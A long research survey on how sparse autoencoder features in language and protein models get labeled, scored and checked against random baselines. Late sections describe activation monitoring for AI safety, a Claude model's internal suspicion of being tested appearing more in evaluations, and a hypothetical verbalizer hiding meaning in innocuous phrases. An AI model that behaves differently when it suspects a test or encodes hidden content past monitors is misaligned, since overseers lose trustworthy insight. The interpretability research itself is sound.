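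Another approach is to set a cutoff, so that the best match on the list is accepted only if it also meets an absolute standard. This helps when the true concept is far from everything on the list, as with the glass rings. When the list contains a near miss, such as "dog" for dogs in sweaters, a wrong or incomplete label can still pass.

### Database entries as labels for a protein model

It is harder to argue that the list contains the right words when a network was trained without captions. Proteins, for example, are chains of amino acids, which come in about twenty common types. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as BERT learned to predict hidden words. This training includes no descriptions of what proteins do.

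In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked for features in a small version of the protein language model ESM-2, with six layers of 320 neurons each. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features per layer and took their labels from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what is known about individual proteins. For example, its entries mark which amino acids bind a metal and which belong to a given domain, a section of the chain with its own structure and often its own function.

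Simon and Zou compared the positions at which each feature was active with the positions annotated for each of 433 concepts. The usual score for this is

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated positions at which the feature is active.

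Feature f/7653 shows why they changed the definition of recall. It is active at two positions in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test data it was active nowhere else, so its precision was 1. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so two positions gave a recall of just 0.011 and an $F_1$ of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted whole domains:

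$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correct active position}}{\text{all domains with the annotation}}.$$

The feature found all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test data, so its recall and its $F_1$ both rose to 1.

The change is sensible, because a feature that marks two positions in every tyrosine recombinase and nothing else is clearly related to tyrosine recombinases. However, a perfect score no longer means that the label describes what the feature marks. As with "bridge", the label is broader than the feature. It covers the whole domain, and the list has no entry for the two positions.

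A label can also be too narrow. Simon and Zou examined three related features that had all received the label for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial proteins. Only one, with an $F_1$ of 0.998, was specific to this family. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 and responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally. A feature matched a concept if its $F_1$ was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. A feature that is active in every annotated domain can match with a precision just above one third, so nearly two thirds of the positions where it is active can lie outside the concept.

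By this standard, up to 2,548 SAE features in a layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of a layer's neurons matched, covering 15 concepts. Because there are far more matching features than labels, a typical label belongs to many features. For example, three features for the binding site of kinases, another family of enzymes, were active on different parts of that site, which the label alone would not show.

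The database also influenced the choice of dictionary. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings. For each SAE, they found the feature that best matched each concept, averaged these best scores, and kept the SAE with the highest average. This criterion is clear and reproducible, but it means the published dictionaries were selected for how well their features match Swiss-Prot concepts.

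A control experiment shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of the network's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the scrambled network, and again selected the SAEs that best matched Swiss-Prot. No feature matched any of the biological concepts, but hundreds strongly matched a single type of amino acid. The type of amino acid is part of the input, so even a scrambled network passes it on. A feature that matches a binding site is therefore much better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single type of amino acid. The control doesn't show whether the features without a match represent something the network learned.

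### What the database leaves out

Most features matched no concept. In the layer with the most matches, about a quarter of the features matched one, and Simon and Zou put the share across layers below 20%. Part of the reason is that they left out concepts that were too rare in their sample, keeping only those with more than 10 separate domains or more than 1,500 amino acids. Other biological lists are even shorter. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that one standard database had only about 350 short functional patterns as of 2025, because finding them by experiment takes so much work.

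Some features that match no database label represent concepts that already have names. When Simon and Zou grouped features by the similarity of their directions, one group had no Swiss-Prot labels. By inspecting it, they identified it as a group for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. For most of the proteins that activated one of these features, Swiss-Prot mentioned the enzyme's activity in its text but marked no binding sites, so a position-by-position comparison had nothing to match. Another feature responded to a helix built from repeats of six amino acids, a known structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate.

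Simon and Zou also had a language model describe 1,200 features and then predict, from each description, how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (correlation 0.11). So the lack of a database match is poor evidence that a feature has no meaning people can express.

Sometimes the error was in the database. One feature marks a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern typical of a certain family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature had the Nudix annotation, and the exception looked much like the others around the marked position. A second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. Simon and Zou found a similar omission for a domain of protein-cutting enzymes, again with support from InterPro. They also proposed new binding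 sites in glycosyltransferases, but these still need to be validated.

These corrections are a benefit of searching without a list, since a feature that had copied the annotations could not have revealed their gaps. But they only extend existing labels to more proteins and don't add new ones. Researchers can recognize an exception as an omission only if the feature agrees with a database entry on most proteins. If the database lacks the concept altogether, every protein that activates the feature counts as an error, and there is no pattern of agreement to suggest that the database is incomplete.

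### The same model with 21% and 100% of its features named

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose chat model to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and answer questions about their functions. They then trained SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the numbers the model stores for each amino acid and uses when it answers. Their list of concepts was much longer than Simon and Zou's, with 562 for individual amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins.

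A list of this length creates about 150 million pairs of features and concepts, and some will match by chance. Lu and colleagues therefore labeled a feature only if it predicted the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. This control scrambles the dictionary, whereas Simon and Zou's scrambles the network. It measures how many labels arbitrary directions would receive, and the random directions in the CLIP example would measure the same thing.

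The share of labeled features can be a misleading summary of how many concepts the features cover. Lu and colleagues also trained an SAE on the output of ESM-C, the protein language model that supplies RumiFold's input, and 21.3% of its features received a label, a larger share than in RumiFold. Most of these labeled features detect protein families. Only 7 of 69 concepts for active sites, the places where an enzyme does its chemistry, had a feature of their own in ESM-C, compared with 19 in RumiFold. For binding sites, 17 of 141 concepts had one in ESM-C and 35 in RumiFold.

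Lu and colleagues treat a missing annotation as a negative, so a feature loses points when it is active on a protein that has a property the database doesn't record. They therefore describe their scores as lower bounds. Biologists knew the enzyme family of TMEM68, a human protein in the paper, but did not determine its function until experiments in 2023. A feature that correctly activated on TMEM68 because of that function would have lost points if scored against a 2022 database. Such penalties presumably fall mostly on features for poorly studied proteins, where researchers would most like to learn something new.

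In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an SAE for the same protein language model, here spelled "ESMC". Like Lu and colleagues' SAE, it has 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, but it reads a different layer. Hu and colleagues report that a group of agents based on the language model GPT-5 had described every feature. Biohub, the research organization that released the SAE, likewise refers to about 16,000 "interpretable biological features" in its *ESMC SAE Overview*.

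With two SAEs of the same size for the same model, one study could name 21.3% of the features and the other all of them. The layer and the training data may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the naming method. A language model can describe a feature without a matching database entry, so it may well have recognized many features that Swiss-Prot misses. It can also write a plausible description of a feature that has no clear meaning. Hu and colleagues give counts for eleven categories, such as structural motifs and ligand-binding sites, which together contain 16,113 features. The remaining 271 features make up 1.7% of the total, and the study mentions no category for features that the agents could not understand.

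Hu and colleagues' experiments don't test the descriptions. A classifier assigned 78.9% of enzymes to the right one of 161 classes, but it used only which features were active, so it would have done equally well with shuffled descriptions. They also point out that the most informative features have fitting descriptions. According to its description, the top feature for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, detects the geometry of a typical hydrolase's active site. But its mutual information with the enzyme class, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, was only 0.025, while a perfect hydrolase detector would have scored above 0.5 on their data. This is weak evidence for the description, though it may still be right, since hydrolases differ and a feature can be specific to some of them.

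### Forcing a label or dropping the feature

| Study | Source of labels | When a feature gets a label | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, main results | 20,000 English words | always | 100% |
| Simon and Zou | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | $F_1$ above 0.5 on two sets of proteins | below 20% |
| Lu and colleagues, RumiFold | 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts | it beats an untrained dictionary | 13.7% |
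| Hu and colleagues | descriptions by GPT-5 agents | always | 100% |

These percentages mainly reflect the rules in the third column, so they aren't a reliable ranking of how understandable the networks are. Forcing a label onto every feature also hides the poor fits. In a results table, "coaster" looks as trustworthy as "bridge", and readers can't tell that its similarity was only 0.31. Researchers can easily avoid this by printing the similarity and the runner-up next to each label. Few readers will take "coaster" literally if they can see that "stain" came next at 0.29.

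If a study drops the unlabeled features and analyzes only the rest, the network will seem to contain only known biology. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* works with features that match functional annotations, such as "ATP binding site". Mutations that weakened one of these features at more positions did more damage to the protein in laboratory tests. The annotations make each prediction easy to explain. But a mutation that affects only unannotated features would add no positions to this count, even if the network represents the damage clearly.

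Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, note that some features learned by DNA models don't correspond to known biology. These may be real patterns that nobody has documented, or accidents of the training data, such as an unusual share of the DNA letters G and C. A fixed list can't be used to tell which dropped features are real patterns, because neither kind matches an entry.

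A researcher can instead keep an unlabeled feature if it proves useful. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) used SAE features of ESM-2 to predict properties of proteins. When a feature helped with the prediction but had no known function, they treated it as a possible sign of an unknown mechanism. Judging features by their usefulness doesn't depend on the list, but it still depends on which properties people have thought to measure.

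Researchers could also extend the "bridge" experiment to measure how a list handles concepts it lacks. They could take, say, 100 features with labels that people have confirmed, remove those labels from the list, and run the matching again. If 90 of the features still pass the cutoff, mostly with wrong labels, the cutoff does little to prevent forced names. If 90 drop out, the cutoff works, but many of the features that drop out in an ordinary run may also have a clear meaning. The test covers only concepts that people already have words for, so the rate could be different for unfamiliar ones.

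## Naming with a language model and scoring the result

A language model can write its own labels instead of choosing from a fixed list, and it is cheap enough to label millions of features, which no team of annotators could do. But it can also write a plausible label for a feature with no clear meaning, so researchers need to test the labels separately.

### Explainers and scorers

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023 and applied it to individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. Bricken and colleagues used the same approach for SAE features later that year. The model that writes the label is called the explainer, and the model that makes the predictions is called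 the scorer.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this into an open-source pipeline with three steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the network and record where each feature is active.
2. Show the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a label, such as "a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue".
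3. Give the scorer the label and other excerpts, and ask which of them activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs about $200. Some features can't be labeled, though, because they are never active in the text used to collect examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of a layer's features were never active in the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were inactive. The choice of text therefore determines which rare features can be labeled. Paulo and colleagues also expect poor labels for features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

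### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored a neuron's label by using it to predict the neuron's activity on each token, then correlating the predicted activity with the actual activity. Most neurons scored poorly. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 scored at least 0.8, according to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

Researchers have usually computed simulation scores mainly on passages where the feature is strongly active. Paulo and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a useful label should above all separate active from inactive texts. They propose two main replacements, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which ones activate the feature. The detection score is the accuracy of these decisions, so guessing gives 0.5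 if half the excerpts are active. In fuzzing, the scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank", but only in texts about rivers. The label "the word 'bank'" can do well in fuzzing, because it identifies the right token in every active excerpt. It will do worse in detection if the inactive excerpts include some about money. The label "rivers" can do well in detection but worse in fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the token. A researcher who computes both scores can therefore see what kind of mistake a label makes.

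Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs an estimated $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for simulation.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgment by having people rate how well 81 labels described a total of 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so labels with higher scores also tended to get higher ratings from people. This is weaker evidence that the scores catch labels that are too broad, because a person who sees the label "food" next to a recipe for cake may well give it the top rating.

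### How labels drift toward familiar categories

Suppose a feature is active only on desserts. Its strongest examples are all about cake, while puddings, ice cream and sweet sauces activate it more weakly. If the explainer is given only the strongest examples, it will probably write "cake". If it is given examples from the whole range, it may write "desserts" or the overly broad "food".

Paulo and colleagues found both kinds of error. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise, specific and better at excluding inactive texts, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more of them but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. Sampling from the full range gave better average scores, so it is the better default, but it doesn't guarantee a label of the right breadth.

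English has a word for desserts but none for soft foods that people eat cold with a spoon, such as yogurt, gazpacho and ice cream. An explainer could describe a feature for these foods in a dozen words, but its instructions are to write a "concise final description" of what the examples have in common, and it needn't mention uninformative examples. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter labels generally more useful and plan to include length in future scores. Short labels are easier to read and search, but preferring them favors concepts that already have a name. The explainer could treat the gazpacho examples as uninformative and label the feature "dairy products".

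Feldhus and Kopf report that language models used as explainers often produce broad or generic summaries, and that the wording depends heavily on the prompt and the model. In a set of labels that Paulo and colleagues didn't select for quality, one feature's label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", a description that covers most nouns. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, while a label for feminine pronouns and nouns in the same set scored 0.95 and 0.88. The lower scores rightly cast doubt on the first label, but they don't show whether the feature has no clear meaning or has one that the explainer failed to express.

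A stronger explainer may not improve the labels much. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those from Llama 70B, and both were similar to labels written by a person. It is therefore reasonable to use a model in place of an annotator, but if both lack the word for a concept, neither will supply it.

Some researchers then filter the results. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on generating labels for SAE features, uses a language model to judge whether a feature is of high quality and has a single meaning. It prompts the model to give low marks if the label is vague or an unrelated list, and to accept a list only if its items share "one unified local property". This removes many poor labels, but it can also remove features that have a single meaning and no name. For example, "yogurt, gazpacho, ice cream" will look like an unrelated list if the model doesn't detect what the items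 share.

### What the wrong texts can hide

The score of a label also depends on which inactive texts the scorer sees. Suppose it sees ten texts that activate the dessert feature and ten random texts that don't, one of which is about some other food. If the scorer applies the label "food" correctly, it gets all ten desserts and nine of the random texts right, so its accuracy is 19/20. If the ten inactive texts are instead about soup, bread and other food that isn't dessert, the scorer still gets the desserts right but wrongly predicts that the feature is active on all the others, and its accuracy falls to 10/20.

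| Label | Accuracy with random inactive texts | Accuracy with inactive texts about other food |
|---|---|---|
| "food" | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| "cake" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "desserts" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random texts lower the narrow label's score much more than the broad label's. A researcher choosing between "food" and "cake" would pick "food" using this test and "cake" using the harder one. If the ten active texts were only the strongest ones, all about cake, "cake" would get a perfect score on either test.

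The problem gets worse when a concept is rare. Suppose a feature activates only on texts about dessert, which make up one text in 10,000, while one in 100 is about other food. In a test with equal numbers of active and random inactive texts, the label "food" would have an expected accuracy of 0.995. Yet in ordinary text, only about one in 100 of the texts that fit the label would activate the feature.

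*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses overbroad labels. To falsify the label "food", a researcher needs texts about food that leave the feature inactive, and random sampling rarely supplies them. Paulo and colleagues also say the choice of inactive examples needs refinement. Choosing texts close to those that activate the feature makes the test harder, but somebody must decide what counts as close. A researcher who sees the feature activate on cake and assumes it represents food would naturally choose soup. If the feature responds to celebrations instead, the texts that would reveal the mistake are about fireworks and wedding speeches.

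Correlated properties can also make a score misleading. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that testing a label's predictions can't show whether the label captures what a feature responds to or something correlated with it, and that a label of the second kind may fail when the data change. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns.

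### Good scores for networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the whole procedure on networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the second, they did this for all the weights except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. The third was the model before training. They then trained SAEs on the trained and randomized models, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

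They measured fuzzing by AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. In many settings, the randomized networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The difference was larger in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

A control experiment by Heap and colleagues helps explain the result. They replaced each token's embedding in the trained network with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores were close to chance. The scoring method therefore doesn't give every feature a high score. A randomized network still receives the same input vector each time the word "return" appears, and an SAE can detect this even after several random layers. The label "the word 'return'" is then accurate, but it describes the text and not anything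 the network has learned. Simon and Zou saw a similar pattern when they scrambled a protein model and found features for single types of amino acid.

To find out whether the features differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads its activity over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

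$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

here in bits. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized networks it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. The trained networks did contain something extra, which the label scores failed to register.

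Entropy is useful because it requires no label and so can't favor concepts that have names, but it doesn't measure meaning. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features responded to tokens more or less at random.

### Good scores for dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomized parts of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

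- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so what each feature responds to is largely fixed in advance. The SAE learns only the threshold for activity and the dictionary directions.

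The interpretability test used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and sampled 200 features from each. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the label to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. The soft-frozen SAEs had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. For one SAE type, BatchTopK, the detailed results give 0.88 and 0.90. The soft-frozen SAEs also did about as well on two other common tests, which look for individual features that match known concepts and use features to edit facts in the model's output.

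A score near 0.9 is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. But the baseline that came so close isn't fully random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise its cosine with that concept from about 0 to 0.6. More importantly, the encoder of a soft-frozen SAE trains freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what labels describe and detection scores test. So it isn't so surprising that a trained encoder can produce features with describable patterns of activity, even if their directions are poor.

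The frozen encoder tests more directly whether random patterns of activity can get good labels. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is well below the share for the trained SAEs but still a lot for features whose responses come from random weights. Korznikov and colleagues show labels for handicapped SAEs that include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Anyone who saw such labels in a paper would probably take them as a sign that the method works.

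A further experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, so incorrect settings don't explain the low recovery.

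Neither study shows that the features of trained SAEs are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Features from a trained network and a random one can both be labeled accurately and still differ in whether they reflect anything the network computes. To support a claim about learning, a researcher needs the difference between the trained and random scores. Korznikov and colleagues found a difference of 0.03, and the 0.90 on its own is almost irrelevant to such a claim.

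### Annotations that do separate trained from random

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINOv2 with two baselines, an untrained SAE and random activity. They used pictures in which people had marked attributes such as "striped belly". For each attribute, they picked up to three features that together were active on nearly the same pictures as the annotation, and measured the overlap with an $F_1$ score. Both baselines scored clearly lower than the trained SAEs. Several existing measures that don't use this kind of matching failed to distinguish the trained SAEs from the baselines reliably, and one rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

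A second test checks whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself or only to something that tends to accompany it. An image generator edits a picture of a bird so that, say, a solid belly becomes striped and everything else stays the same. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity for the features matched to the new attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the change for those matched to the old one, the score is

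$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose there are 100 such pairs. Features for stripes are active on 10 pictures before the edit and 70 after it. Features for solid bellies are active on 80 before and 30 after. The score is $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$, out of a possible 2. The actual scores for the untrained SAE and for random activity were near zero.

This is good evidence that SAE training has an effect that scores can detect, at least in image models. It doesn't overturn the two null tests, because Klotz and colleagues didn't use networks with random weights, and a completely untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one with a trained encoder. Their test also didn't use labels written by a language model.

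The test succeeds partly because people supplied the concepts. Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with human concepts and use annotations to represent human judgment. A feature for an unannotated feather pattern can't raise the score, however consistently the network uses it. They acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit what the test can measure. If researchers chose between SAEs by this score, as Simon and Zou did with a similar score based on a protein database, they would favor dictionaries that match existing categories. It is safer to use the score to check whether an SAE learned anything than to optimize the SAE for it.

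### Translating activations straight into text

Some newer methods, several of them from Anthropic, turn an activation directly into words, so they have no features to name. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is less likely to reveal problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop ways to monitor a model's activations directly.

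The simplest of these methods return a list of tokens. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts represented at an intermediate layer by using that layer's average effect on later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by computing this effect separately for different groups of activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. They then filtered out "spurious readout tokens". The method is better than its predecessors at finding intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But its output consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it again names concepts from a fixed list, and a researcher who filters the tokens needs a criterion for which ones are spurious.

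Natural language autoencoders return whole descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error

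$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

The result resembles an SAE with English text instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, $1 - L / \mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This fraction is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

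This approach can find things nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Because the training data are independent evidence, this is a success for a method that started without a list of possible causes.

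### A good reconstruction from a false description

There is no separate naming step here, but people's vocabulary enters during training. Nothing in the formula for $L$ requires the descriptions to be readable or true. Imagine a rule $\pi$ that exchanges descriptions one for one, so that the verbalizer writes "a recipe" whenever it would have written "a contract", and the reverse. If the reconstructor undoes the exchange before it does anything else, then

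$$R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),$$

and the error is exactly the same as before. Every description of a contract or a recipe is now false, and the fraction of variance explained hasn't changed.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but doesn't show that the description is correct. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for a wider audience, explains that reconstruction is used anyway because nobody knows what an activation encodes and so can't check the description directly.

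Two other parts of the training keep the text in ordinary English. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets, and the verbalizer learns to produce such a summary from the activation at the snippet's last token. This step alone gives a fraction of variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from Claude's way of describing texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that even the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings persist to the end of training.

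The descriptions often contain false details. When a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right and that claims which recur on neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so they read the descriptions mainly for themes. This is sensible, but it gives the most weight to the broad and familiar parts of a description.

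Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that during training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also gained more unsupported details. Chen attributes part of this problem to the reconstructor making a single prediction. Suppose, in one dimension, that one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 in six cases out of eight, −2 in one and 2 in one. For both, the best single prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training scores them equally although they describe different situations. Chen's alternative models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in false details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses the same problem by training on preferences between descriptions.

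A description in familiar words can also imply too much, even when it gets the theme right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that mentions of Claude's suspicion that it is being tested appear more often in the descriptions during tests than in real use, and less often after they make the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but argue that it could equally be a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, which would change in the same way. People find "it suspects a test" the most natural description of that state.

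### Reporting something that has no word

A description of several sentences can express far more than a one-word label. For example, there is no single word for soft foods eaten cold with a spoon, but that phrase describes them. Direct translation should therefore reduce the bias from short labels and fixed lists. It is less clear what happens when the network represents something that people couldn't easily describe at any length.

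The verbalizer could leave it out, which would make the reconstruction worse, or write something roughly similar. It could also consistently use a familiar phrase that rarely comes up otherwise, such as "a drink coaster", and the reconstructor could learn what the phrase now stands for. This third option gives the best reconstruction, but a reader would see the phrase as an ordinary mistake about coasters. Some of the false details in the descriptions might be codes of this kind, although simple guessing is enough to explain a wrong king.

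Without the penalty, training might produce something closer to a new vocabulary, with strings of text that stand for whatever the network represents but that people couldn't read. The penalty discourages such strings to keep the descriptions readable, so human-vocabulary bias is in effect one of the terms that training optimizes.

The unexplained variance measures how much the text failed to capture. When the fraction explained is 0.6 to 0.8, the reconstruction misses 20% to 40% of the variance. Some of this may be structure we have no words for, but some may be noise, or information that a better verbalizer could have put into plain English. A researcher could subtract the reconstruction from each activation, train SAEs on the remainders with several seeds, and check whether the same features keep appearing. The explained part needs checking too, because a phrase like "a drink coaster"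 can raise the fraction explained without helping the reader understand what the network represents.

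## Checking that a label singles out one feature and says what it does

A label can pass its detection test, beat the random baselines, and still fit many other features equally well. It can also be right about which texts activate a feature but wrong about how the feature affects the network's output. Detection scores don't reveal either problem, so researchers need other tests.

### One label for 101 features

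McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 SAE features that experts had labeled by hand with only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. McCann calls this descriptive collision, the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one unit has many meanings. Collision can occur even if every feature has one clear meaning and every label is true.

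The labels averaged about three words. The experts could also add notes, some of which record differences that the labels leave out. One "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, another in several languages, and others make the network predict words such as "are" and "were". Grammar has a standard term for plural nouns but none for plural nouns in algebra, so the shared label describes only what the features have in common. In such cases human-vocabulary bias hides a distinction that the network may be making, although the features still appear in the account of the network.

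To measure how far labels narrow down the candidates, McCann uses mutual information. Suppose someone picks one of $N$ features at random, and call the feature $F$ and its label $A$. Identifying the feature without the label takes $H(F) = \log_2 N$ bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the candidates. Once the label is known, $H(F \mid A)$ bits remain on average. The label therefore supplies

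$$I(F;A) = H(F) - H(F \mid A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

bits, where $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$.

Take eight features, so that $H(F) = 3$. Four share one label, two share another, and two have labels of their own. A reader who sees the first label still has four candidates, or 2 bits to go. The second label leaves 1 bit and the unique labels leave none. The average is

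$$H(F \mid A) = \tfrac{4}{8} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{8} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{8} \cdot 0 = 1.25,$$

so the labels supply $3 - 1.25 = 1.75$ bits.

In the experts' corpus, the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits correspond on average to a choice among about seven features, but few readers face a choice of that size. More than half of the labels (129 of 235) apply to only one feature each, while "plural nouns" applies to 101 and accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

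McCann counts two features as colliding even if they come from different layers. These are different features, since each layer has its own SAE, but researchers usually know which layer they are looking at. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 layers, so a reader who knows the layer has about six candidates on average. The ten features labeled "she" are a clearer case because they all come from the same place in the network.

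### How far the corpus exaggerates the overlap

The labels come from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who chose features for their role in particular behaviors, mainly subject-verb agreement, rather than at random. They gave Pythia-70M pairs of inputs that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much more likely it was to predict "is" than "are". They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference and kept those above a threshold. A second task involved a classifier that confused people's professions with their gender. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that similar work with SAEs also found agreement circuits in Gemma 2 2B, the other network in the corpus.

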